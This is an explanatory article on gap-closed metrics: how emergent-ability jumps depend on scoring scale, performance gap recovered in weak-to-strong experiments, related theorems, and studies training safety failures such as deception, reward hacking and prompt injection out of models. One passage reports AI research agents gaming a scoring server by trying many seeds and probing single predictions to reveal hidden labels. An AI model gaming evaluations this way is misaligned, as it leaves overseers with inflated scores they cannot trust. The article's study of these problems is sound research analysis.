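In the third test, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with network size. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. In networks that classify handwritten characters, accuracy on single characters also rose smoothly with size, but a jump appeared when a network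 had to classify several characters correctly to score at all.

### What the mechanism does to a gap fraction

Suppose that an AI agent has to complete 20 steps without a mistake. The success rate per step is 0.90 at the baseline, 0.95 after a fix and 0.99 for the reference. (The case is invented, and its figures are own arithmetic from these three rates.) Per step, the gap fraction is

(0.95 − 0.90) / (0.99 − 0.90) = 0.05 / 0.09 = 0.56

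For the whole task, each rate goes to the 20th power:

(0.358 − 0.122) / (0.818 − 0.122) = 0.237 / 0.696 = 0.34

The same fix closes 56% of the gap per step and 34% per task. The difference grows with the length of the task:

| Steps in the task | Baseline success | Success after the fix | Reference success | Gap fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% | 56% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% | 51% |
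| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% | 34% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% | 1.6% |

On a logarithmic scale of success rate, the gap fraction is 57% for a task of any length, because ln(p^L) = L × ln p, so the number of steps L multiplies all three scores equally and cancels. Cross-entropy loss uses this scale, which is why a loss curve can look steady while task success does not.

Published figures show the effect too. Berti and colleagues cite results by Ganguli and colleagues on three-digit addition, where models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. Take the smallest as the baseline and the largest as the reference. By exact match, the middle model closes 7/79 = 9% of the gap. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, the success rates per digit are the cube roots of the scores, or 22%, 43% and 93%, and the middle model closes 30%. On the logarithmic scale it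 closes 2.08 / 4.38 = 47%. (All three fractions are own arithmetic. Many of these sums have four digits, which would make the fraction per digit 34%.)

Whether improvement appears to accelerate also depends on the measurement scale. Exact-match accuracy rises by 21 points per tenfold increase in model size between the first two models and by 64 points between the last two. For per-digit accuracy, the gain per tenfold increase slows from 64 points to 44 (our calculations from the same figures).

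The result depends heavily on the assumption that steps succeed or fail independently, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge does not hold exactly. If an agent that gets one step right always gets the others right, its success rate for the task equals its success rate per step, and the fix closes 56% of the gap on both measures. A researcher therefore cannot calculate the fraction for the task from the per-step rates alone, and needs success counts from runs of whole tasks.

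### What smoothness does and does not prove

The p^L calculation shows that a sudden rise in a score is not by itself evidence of a sudden change in the model. Anyone who claims such a change needs to rule out a steady gain distorted by the metric. The calculation also shows that a model can improve greatly on each step of a long task and still close only a small fraction of the measured gap.

If scores rise at every step up in model size, some monotone transformation will space them evenly, even for an ability that really does appear suddenly. The smoothness of a scale therefore doesn't show that it is the right one. The first two tests still have some force because token edit distance and the Brier score were existing types of metric, not curves fitted to the results afterwards. Token edit distance also captures information that exact match discards, since two models that get every answer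 wrong can differ in how many digits they get right.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo write that nothing in their paper should be read as a claim that large language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some reported ones appear to be mirages. They add that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, which may themselves have thresholds. Whether users experience the whole outcome or its parts is a question about harm, which can't be answered with the algebra. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, saying, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the notion of emergence.

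### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct reply. They trained more than 30 language models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 datasets. They plotted performance against pre-training loss (the average loss on the general text the models learn from) instead of model size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size.

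Performance improved steadily from the start on eight of the datasets, but on the other four it stayed at chance until the pre-training loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. Those four are MMLU and C-Eval, which contain multiple-choice exam questions in English and Chinese respectively, and GSM8K and its Chinese translation, which contain math word problems. The threshold of 2.2 would not apply to other models, since pre-training loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens.

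Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The threshold remained under both. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, which a model can get without knowing any answers, by giving each of the four options a probability of 25% on every question.

A worked case shows how the Brier score can mislead here (own arithmetic). Suppose that a model always gives option A a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each, whatever the question, and that the correct answers are spread evenly over the options. Its Brier score is 0.12 when A is correct and 1.32 otherwise, for an average of 1.02. If it learns to give every option 0.25 instead, the score improves to 0.75. Taking a perfect score of 0 as the reference, it has closed

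(0.75 − 1.02) / (0 − 1.02) = 26%

of the gap, although its accuracy and its average probability for the correct option both stay at 25%. Some of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores could have come about in this way, and the Brier score alone would not reveal it.

Du and colleagues found that performance stays flat until the loss falls below 2.2, then climbs gradually. This supports the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable better than the claim that they appear instantly. It is still a serious problem for the mirage explanation, because a monotone transformation gives equal scores to models that had equal scores before, so it cannot turn a flat stretch into a rising one. Only a metric that uses more information about the models could reveal progress in the flat stretch, and the probability of the correct option did not reveal any.

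### Probability on the wrong options

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) returned to the question of how the loss can improve while performance on multiple-choice questions stays flat. They studied five families of language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced how researchers get from a model's probabilities to its accuracy. The model first assigns a probability to the correct answer among everything it could write. Researchers then divide this by the total probability of the listed options and mark the question as right if the correct option has the largest share.

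For each question, the researchers calculated how strongly the score correlates with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Only about 40% did after dividing that probability by the total for all answer options. Switching next to the Brier score changed the correlations little, and then switching to accuracy weakened them further. The metrics ranked in the same order in at least 82% of the comparisons across benchmarks, model families and summary statistics.

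The division causes the problem because it makes the score depend on the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option of a four-way question a probability of 0.4. The model is right if it gives each wrong option 0.2, but wrong if it puts the remaining 0.6 on one of them. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as compute increases, but that the probability on wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude even when the correct option has the same probability. These differences do not average out over many questions.

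A model can get worse at choosing the correct answer even as its loss on that answer improves. In an invented example, the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.02 to 0.10, so the loss on it falls from 3.91 to 2.30. If the probability of the strongest wrong option also rises, from 0.01 to 0.15, the model switches to the wrong answer. Safety tests in which a model chooses between a safe and an unsafe response have the same weakness. A fix could close much of the gap in the loss on safe responses and still leave the model choosing unsafe ones, if it makes those more probable too.

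These results also qualify the 2023 paper's advice that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting. The Brier score is continuous, but like accuracy it depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options, so switching to it did not restore predictability. This may also be why the threshold that Du and colleagues found remained when they used the Brier score.

### Training runs that fall into two clusters

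Most studies of scale train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models of each size that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. In one experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded.

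As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. The share of runs that reached 20% accuracy generally rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. A curve through one run per model size can therefore look smooth or abrupt depending on which seeds the researcher used. On a related counting task, some seeds gave nearly straight lines and others gave sharp jumps, with the same data and settings.

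They then checked whether exact match had created the two clusters by replacing it with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities. The clusters remained. In a second experiment, they reset the final layers of a half-billion-parameter language model and trained it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs stayed near 0% accuracy because they had not learned the multiple-choice format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The runs also formed more than one cluster when measured by loss on MMLU (a statistical test rejected a single cluster, p < 0.001), but only one when measured by loss on the training data.

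This is strong evidence that the metric does not create every jump. However, it comes from small models and partly reset ones, and the MMLU result is largely about learning a format. It also does not fully support either side of the dispute, because individual models do differ sharply, but the probability of success can change gradually with size. There is also a threshold, since no model with fewer than three layers learned to add the longer numbers, but most runs only began to succeed at larger sizes.

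Clusters like these have a surprising effect on gap fractions. Suppose that every run scores either 10% or 90%, that a fix raises the share of successful runs from 20% to 60%, and that the reference always succeeds. The average scores are 26%, 58% and 90%, so the gap fraction is 32/64 = 50%. If a researcher converts each run's score to log-odds before averaging, the result is again 50%, and so it is on any other scale where the reference has a finite score. With only two possible scores, every rescaling amounts to a straight line between them, and the fraction depends only on the shares of successful runs:

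(0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.50

A researcher who trains one model per condition would not see this. If the baseline run failed, the gap fraction would be either 0% or 100%, and if it succeeded, there would be no gap to close. Here the number of runs matters far more than the scale. (The scores and shares are invented. In real data the clusters have some width, so the choice of scale would still matter a little.)

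### Sudden misbehaviour during fine-tuning

Berti and colleagues' survey covers harmful behaviours, including the broad misalignment that can follow when developers fine-tune a model on a narrow task. If such behaviour seems to appear suddenly during training, the cause could be a sudden change in the model or only a cut-off in the measurement.

Suppose a model chooses between a safe and a misaligned answer to each prompt, and the probability of the misaligned answer is 0.30, 0.40, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60 at five successive points during fine-tuning. If the developers always take the more probable answer, the failure rate is 0% at the first three points and 100% at the last two, although the probability rises by only 0.04 between the third and fourth. A fix that lowers the final model's probability from 0.60 to 0.48 would close the entire gap in failure rate. It would close only 20% of the gap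 in probability, measured against a model that never gives the misaligned answer (own arithmetic: 0.12 / 0.60).

To find out which kind of onset they have, the developers could record the probability of misaligned answers at each checkpoint and repeat the fine-tuning with many random seeds. A steady rise in probability would mean the cut-off made the onset look sudden. A long flat stretch followed by a climb, or seeds that fall into separate clusters, would point to a change in the models themselves.

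### Which reported jumps remain

Berti and colleagues, whose survey also covers work from 2026, conclude that continuous metrics smooth out some reported jumps but not others. Multi-digit arithmetic scored by exact match is the clearest case of a jump that the metric exaggerates. They also list several tasks, including French-to-English translation, on which jumps remained under metrics that give partial credit. The translation result is weak evidence because it relies on BLEU, which measures the overlap between a translation and a reference text. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo point out that BLEU drops to zero if no sequence of four words matches, and in their simulations it fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly.

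The survey also describes a study by Sun and Wang of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition as model size increased. This counts against the idea that jumps are common, but a curve fitted to thousands of models would look gradual even if every model family jumped, as long as the families jumped at different sizes.

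A study by Gu and colleagues, which Berti and colleagues also discuss, provides a better counterexample. They trained models on web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies and tested how many of the facts the models learned. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost nothing, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. A similar transition occurred with model size, and both transitions remained when the researchers measured loss on held-out data, a continuous metric. So for some abilities, progress towards the reference can stay close to zero over a wide range and then rise steeply, in cross-entropy as well as in accuracy.

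## Weak-to-strong training experiments

Developers mostly steer language models by having people rate their answers. This works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and they may be unable to do so for a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, proposed studying the problem with a weak model in place of the human supervisor, and they scored the outcome with performance gap recovered (PGR). Each experiment has three steps:

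1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on true labels. Its test score is the baseline. The small model then labels a fresh set of examples, making some mistakes.
2. They fine-tune a large model, the student, on these weak labels.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its test score is the reference, which Burns and colleagues call the strong ceiling.

PGR is the gap fraction with the student's score as the score after the fix.

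A student that reproduces all of the weak model's answers, including the wrong ones, has a PGR of 0. A student can score higher only by correctly answering some questions that the weak model gets wrong. Whether it does so depends on the kind of errors the weak model makes as well as their number. In one experiment with simple classifiers, Burns and colleagues flipped true labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the weak models' labels. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves. When the weak model's errors instead followed a pattern that the student could reproduce exactly, the student improved little on the weak model.

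### The results of 2023

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in training compute, and calculated PGR from accuracy on three tasks. The first was answering yes-or-no questions from 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and commonsense reasoning. The answers were balanced between yes and no, so guessing gave 50% accuracy. The second task was finding the best first move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modelling, or predicting which of two ChatGPT responses a human rater preferred.

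On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over 50%. Training with a "confidence loss" helped further. This loss mixes the weak label with the student's current answer, so the student can more easily keep an answer that contradicts the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

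PGR was lower on the other two tasks. On chess, it was close to zero for the smallest supervisors and above 40% only when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modelling, it was usually about 10%. Further training on the text of the conversations, combined with stopping when accuracy on true labels peaked, raised this to 30–40%. But a developer with only weak supervision would not have the true labels needed to find that stopping point.

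The chess results also show a limitation of PGR unrelated to scale. Some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than a model of the same size not trained on weak labels. PGR measures improvement over the weak model's score, so it can be positive even when training on weak labels has made the student worse.

### AI agents and a PGR of 0.97

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes using AI agents to search for better training methods. The weak model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, had half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had four billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. The training examples came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test used held-out examples from both, plus examples from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which had supplied no training data.

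Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, so they could use test scores to guide their search. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others changed one prediction at a time and checked whether PGR rose, which revealed the true label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the researchers detected and disqualified such hacks. Even so, the best of many legitimate submissions will tend to score higher on that test set than on new data.

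Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative. The researchers applied the agents' best method to judging mathematical answers and code, retuning only its settings. It reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned method scored about half that. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical post says it had scored 0.78 on the original task. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of extracting the large model's preferences was too crude. The 0.5 points are a raw gain, so comparing them with a PGR of 0.97 would require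 the baseline and reference scores at production scale.

The post reports PGR without the accuracies behind it, so neither 0.23 nor 0.97 can be recomputed in log-odds from the published text. The size of the difference would depend on the missing accuracies. Suppose that PGR was calculated from a single overall accuracy and that the weak model scored 60%. The two results would then convert as follows (own arithmetic from invented end points):

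| Reference accuracy | Student accuracy at PGR 0.23 and 0.97 | Gap fraction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% and 79.4% | 20% and 96% |
| 99% | 69.0% and 97.8% | 9% and 81% |

The agents' method recovers more of the gap in both rows. It would do so on any strictly monotone scale, because the two results share a baseline and a reference. But if the reference was 99% accurate, a method that had recovered "almost all" of the gap would still have almost a fifth of it left when measured in log-odds.

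### Published accuracies converted to log-odds

Two papers print the accuracies that a conversion needs. Burns and colleagues tested image classification on ImageNet, with AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, as the weak model. Their students used features from two stronger networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8, which had learned from images without labels. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* trained Qwen-7B on labels from five smaller language models, using science questions from SciQ. Pythia-1.4B, the least accurate of the five, scored 0.685, its student 0.775 and the reference 0.898. In log-odds these are 0.777, 1.237 and 2.175, so the gap fraction is

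(1.237 − 0.777) / (2.175 − 0.777) = 0.460 / 1.398 = 0.33

compared with a published PGR of 0.42. The table gives the same calculation for all seven pairs (own arithmetic from the published accuracies):

| Weak model and student | Weak accuracy | Student accuracy | Reference accuracy | PGR in accuracy | Gap fraction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% | 57% |
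| AlexNet, ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% | 38% |
| Pythia-1.4B, Qwen-7B | 68.5% | 77.5% | 89.8% | 42% | 33% |
| GPT2-Large, Qwen-7B | 71.7% | 80.8% | 89.8% | 50% | 41% |
| OPT-1.3B, Qwen-7B | 69.9% | 80.7% | 89.8% | 54% | 44% |
| BLOOM-1B1, Qwen-7B | 72.9% | 82.3% | 89.8% | 56% | 46% |
| TinyLlama, Qwen-7B | 73.1% | 83.2% | 89.8% | 60% | 51% |

The measured fraction of the gap closed differs between scales by 1 to 10 percentage points here, far less than the 34 points in the worked case that began with a 40% failure rate. The difference is smaller because log-odds are almost a straight-line function of accuracy near 50% and curve sharply only as accuracy approaches 100%. For Pythia-1.4B, one extra point of accuracy adds 2.4 times as much to the log-odds at the reference as at the baseline. This factor is 1.06 for AlexNet and ResNet-50, and was 24 in the worked case.

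The same PGR would correspond to a very different fraction in log-odds if the accuracies were closer to 100%. Suppose a weak model scores 90%, its student 94% and the reference 99.5%. The PGR is 4/9.5 = 42%, as it was for Pythia-1.4B, but the fraction of the gap closed in log-odds is only 18% (own arithmetic).

The difference between the two scales depends on the distance from baseline to reference as well as on how high the reference is. Lang and colleagues ran two SciQ experiments, both with a reference of 93.4%. In the first, the student rose from 64.7% to 83.3%, closing 65% of the gap in accuracy and 49% in log-odds. In the second, the student rose from 83.8% to 90.6%, closing 71% and 62% (own arithmetic). The difference is smaller in the second experiment because it covers a shorter stretch of the curve, over which the slope changes less.

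Changing the scale does not reorder the results for the five weak language models in the table, though it could have, because each model is a different baseline. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong* also reports a version of each experiment with a confidence loss, and among all ten results one pair swaps places. Pythia-1.4B with the confidence loss closes slightly more of the gap than GPT2-Large without it when measured in accuracy (50.7% against 50.3%), but slightly less in log-odds (40.5% against 40.7%). Both differences are much smaller than the variation between training runs, so the swap is not meaningful.

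The choice of student can matter more than the choice of scale. On ImageNet, the ViT-B/8 student reached 64.2% accuracy and the ResNet-50 student 60.7%, but ViT-B/8 had a lower PGR because its reference was much higher. A developer choosing a classifier to deploy would want ViT-B/8, even though it closed a smaller fraction of the gap on either scale.

### PGR as a ratio of squared errors

Theorists have tried to explain why a student can outperform its supervisor, and several of their results concern loss instead of accuracy. *Discrepancies are Virtue* defines PGR using excess risk, which is the mean squared difference between a model's prediction and the true value. Each model predicts a number by linear regression on a fixed set of features. The weak model learns from noisy labels, and both models could represent the true relationship almost exactly with enough data.

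Let d_w be the number of dimensions that the weak model's features span, d_s the number for the student, d_o the overlap between them, and N the number of weak labels. If representation errors are negligible compared with the noise, then

PGR ≥ 1 − d_o/d_w − (d_s/N) × (d_w − d_o)/d_w

The student inherits the weak model's errors in the features they share, however many weak labels it trains on. Errors from the features they don't share act as random noise and average out as N grows. With the dimensions used in the paper's simulations (d_w = 200 and d_s = 100) and 1,000 weak labels, the formula guarantees a PGR of at least 85.5% for an overlap of 10 dimensions and at least 49.5% for an overlap of 90 (own arithmetic).

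Those percentages apply to squared error. Many researchers report its square root, which has the same units as the quantity predicted. If the reference has almost no excess risk, a PGR of 85.5% leaves 14.5% of the weak model's squared error, but √0.145 = 38% of its root-mean-square error. On the root-mean-square scale, the guaranteed PGR therefore falls from 85.5% to 62%, and the other guarantee falls from 49.5% to 29% (own arithmetic). Taking the square root does not affect the proof, but it changes the fraction more than switching to log-odds changed any of the published results above.

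### The misfit theorem

A second line of theory relates the student's improvement to its *misfit*, the average disagreement between the trained student and the weak model. Charikar and colleagues proved the first such theorem in 2024 for squared loss, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, restate and extend it. It needs three assumptions:

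- The true function is one that the student could learn. Theorists call this realizability.
- If the student could learn two functions, it could also learn any weighted average of them. This is convexity.
- Training finds the learnable function closest to the weak labels in mean squared error.

For each input, let g be the true value, w the weak model's prediction and s the student's. Expanding the square gives

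mean of (g − w)² = mean of (g − s)² + mean of (s − w)² + 2 × mean of (g − s)(s − w)

The last term cannot be negative. If it were, moving the student's predictions slightly towards the truth would also bring them closer to the weak labels. Convexity and realizability ensure that the student could learn these new predictions, but training has already found the closest ones. Dropping the term leaves

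student's error ≤ weak model's error − misfit

If the reference model learns the true function, its error is zero, so the gap fraction in squared loss is at least the misfit divided by the weak model's error. Researchers can estimate the misfit without true labels, but they need some to estimate the weak model's error. If the student can reproduce the weak model perfectly, the misfit is zero, so the theorem's lower bound on the improvement is also zero.

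The theorem depends on squared loss because its proof treats the three functions as corners of a triangle and uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which does not measure distance as ordinary geometry does.

### The extension to cross-entropy

Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the result with Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures. Each starts from a strictly convex function ψ, one that curves upwards everywhere, and measures how far the tangent line at y falls below ψ at x:

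D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y)

Choosing ψ(x) = x² gives the squared difference (x − y)². Choosing ψ(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probabilities,

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If p is the true probability of an answer and q is the model's, the expected cross-entropy equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q plus a term that depends only on p. That term is the same for every model, so it cancels from the gap fraction. Like all Bregman divergences, the KL divergence obeys a version of the Pythagorean inequality, so the student's cross-entropy is again at most the weak model's cross-entropy minus the misfit.

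However, the new theorem does not cover ordinary training. The proof requires training to minimise D(student, weak model), whereas standard training on weak labels minimises D(weak model, student), which is a different quantity. Convexity also fails for a standard classifier, because the average of two logistic curves is not a logistic curve. Mulgund and Pabbaraju avoid this problem by training a weighted mixture of k classifiers on top of the student's features. The guarantee then holds up to an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

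They tested this with k = 100, using GPT-2 as the weak model and three larger versions of it as students. On all four language datasets, every student had a lower test loss than the weak model, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the loss fell by less than the misfit, which could not happen if the inequality's assumptions held. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute this largely to the realizability assumption failing, since even students trained on true labels had a substantial loss. When they measured loss against the predictions of the best such student instead of the true labels, the reduction in loss was much closer to the misfit.

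Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed both realizability and convexity. They average over the randomness in training both models and obtain

student's expected error ≤ weak model's expected error − expected misfit + ε

Here ε is the product of the student's distance to the truth and its distance to the average of the weak models that could have produced it. The inequality guarantees an improvement only if ε is smaller than the misfit. Checking this directly would require true labels, because ε depends on the truth. Xu and colleagues also prove an inequality whose misfit term matches the standard training objective, but it bounds D(student, truth) instead of D(truth, student), the divergence behind the usual test loss.

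### Lower loss with lower accuracy

None of these inequalities guarantees a gain in accuracy, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju acknowledge this about their own. On three of the four language datasets in their experiments, accuracy never fell as the students grew larger, so loss and accuracy often improve together. But accuracy can fall even when every assumption of the theorem holds.

Suppose that the true probability of "yes" is 0.6 for every input, and that the student can only give one probability for all inputs. The true function is then learnable, and so is any average of learnable functions. The weak model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on two-thirds of inputs and 0.10 on the rest. Minimising D(student, weak model) sets the student's log-odds to the average of the weak model's, which is −0.599, or a probability of 0.355. The scores are (own arithmetic):

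| Measure | Weak model | Student | Reference | Gap fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.927 | 0.797 | 0.673 | 51% |
| Accuracy | 53% | 40% | 60% | −200% |

The loss falls by 0.13, which equals the misfit, because the student no longer gives a probability as low as 0.10 to an answer that is usually right. But it gives "yes" a probability of 0.355 on every input, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so it always answers "no" and is right only 40% of the time. The weak model answered "yes" on two-thirds of inputs and was right more often. A study could truthfully report that the student recovered half of the performance gap, measured by loss, or that it fell further below the weak model than the reference was above it, measured by accuracy.

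A sufficiently low average loss limits the error rate, but here the student's loss is above ln 2 (about 0.693), so the limit allows any error rate. The theorems guarantee that the student's loss is lower than the weak model's, but if the weak model's loss is high, the student's can still be too high to guarantee anything about accuracy.

### What calibration adds

Cross-entropy loss can also improve without any change in a model's answers. Suppose a weak model answers yes-or-no questions with 95% confidence and is right 70% of the time. A student gives the same answers with 70% confidence. Its loss is 0.611 instead of 0.935, because its confidence now matches its accuracy. If the reference model is right 90% of the time and has 90% confidence, its loss is 0.325. The student has then closed 53% of the gap in cross-entropy and 0% of the gap in accuracy (own arithmetic). This may help a user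 who relies on the stated confidence to decide which answers to check, but it makes no difference to a system that acts on every answer.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) treats calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, separately. For classification, it derives upper and lower bounds on the student's generalization and calibration errors. Both errors depend on the weak model and the training objective, so an accurate but badly calibrated weak model is not enough for the student to do well on both. The paper also concludes that students should avoid training for too long on weak labels. Burns and colleagues had observed the same danger in reward modelling, where the accuracy of a student much larger than its supervisor, measured on true labels, often rose at first and then began to fall before the student had seen all the training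 data once.

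## Experiments that train safety failures out of models

In weak-to-strong experiments, the reference is another trained model, which also makes mistakes. Researchers who train a specific misbehaviour out of a model often use a perfect score as the reference instead. Chen and colleagues did this in an August 2026 study in which AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 designed fixes for ten kinds of failure. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and saw the scores before its next attempt. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They could not train the models on answers from a stronger model.

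### Safety headroom closed

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculate the gap fraction with the untrained model as baseline and a perfect score of 1 as reference:

closed fraction = (score after training − baseline score) / (1 − baseline score)

Each failure has three to five benchmarks. The headline figure, safety headroom closed, is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on those benchmarks (the nth root of the product of n fractions). This figure is zero if any benchmark stays at or below its baseline. A separate check rejects methods that significantly reduce the model's performance in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

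If the score is the share of safe responses, the closed fraction is also the share of failures that the training removed. Writing q for the failure rate,

closed fraction = 1 − q after training / q before training

Closing 80% of the headroom therefore divides the failure rate by five, whether it started at 40% or at 4%. The last column of the table applies this formula to the best method for each failure (own arithmetic, assuming that every benchmark closed the same fraction):

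| Failure | Behaviour | Headroom closed | Failures divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 25 |
| Deception | Stating something it privately knows to be false | 82% | 5.6 |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data | 79% | 4.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 3.0 |
| Social bias | Letting demographic group shape the content | 60% | 2.5 |
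| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | 57% | 2.3 |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% | 1.7 |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source does not support | 40% | 1.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% | 1.6 |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 1.4 |

The 14-point difference between deception and reward hacking corresponds to a further 4.5-fold cut in failures, which is a larger cut than the 34-point difference between sycophancy and social bias corresponds to. However, some of the benchmarks measure calibration, and a calibration score of 0.9 does not mean that one response in ten was unsafe.

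Chen and colleagues tested a failure on a model only if every safety benchmark had a baseline between 0.05 and 0.9 and at least 25 scorable samples. A model that scores below 0.05 might lack the ability to do the task, and one that scores above 0.9 has little room to improve. They chose the qualifying model with the most room to improve.

The upper limit also keeps the fractions from becoming too noisy. The benchmarks have about 200 test examples on average, so one response changes the score by half a percentage point. That is 1.2% of the headroom when the baseline is 0.577, 5% when it is 0.9 and 50% when it is 0.99 (own arithmetic). But because of the limit, every model in the main experiments started at least 10 points short of a perfect score, so the percentages may not carry over to a model that fails only 1% of the time.

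### How the average changes the result

Suppose that a method closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the headroom on three benchmarks. The two averages are

arithmetic mean = (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.63

geometric mean = (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.43

Chen and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that an agent could not succeed by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the others. In one of their experiments, an agent team optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9% of its headroom. The same method closed −11.9% and 2.0% on two other benchmarks from the suite. The arithmetic mean of the three is 20%, but the geometric mean is zero under the study's rule (own arithmetic).

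The choice of average also affects how large the difference between methods looks. To find out whether the training objective or the data mattered more for sycophancy, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with restrictions. Two runs allowed only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. A third run added a term that compares the model's outputs with those of a frozen copy. The paper gives the headroom closed on two of the three benchmarks, and the total implies the third (own arithmetic for the third benchmark and the arithmetic mean):

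| Methods allowed | Feedback | Social sycophancy | Answers (implied) | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on public data | 41.0% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 15% |
| Fine-tuning on any permitted data | 37.0% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 4.5% | 13% |
| The same, with the frozen copy | 61.9% | 12.9% | 8.2% | 18.7% | 28% |
| No restriction | 67.7% | 33.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 36% |

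The runs rank in the same order under both averages, so the conclusion that the objective mattered more still holds. But the unrestricted run closed 4.4 times as much headroom as the public-data run by the geometric mean, and only 2.4 times as much by the arithmetic mean. Each row also reports a single run, so small differences are unreliable.

The geometric mean does have one advantage when the right reference is in doubt. Let b be the baseline, f the score after training and r the reference on each of n benchmarks. The geometric mean of the gap fractions is then

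(product of all f − b)^(1/n) / (product of all r − b)^(1/n)

The denominator is the same for every method, so replacing a perfect score with 0.99 multiplies all the totals by the same factor and leaves the methods in the same order. But with an arithmetic mean, each reference affects its benchmark's weight, so changing the references can reorder the methods.

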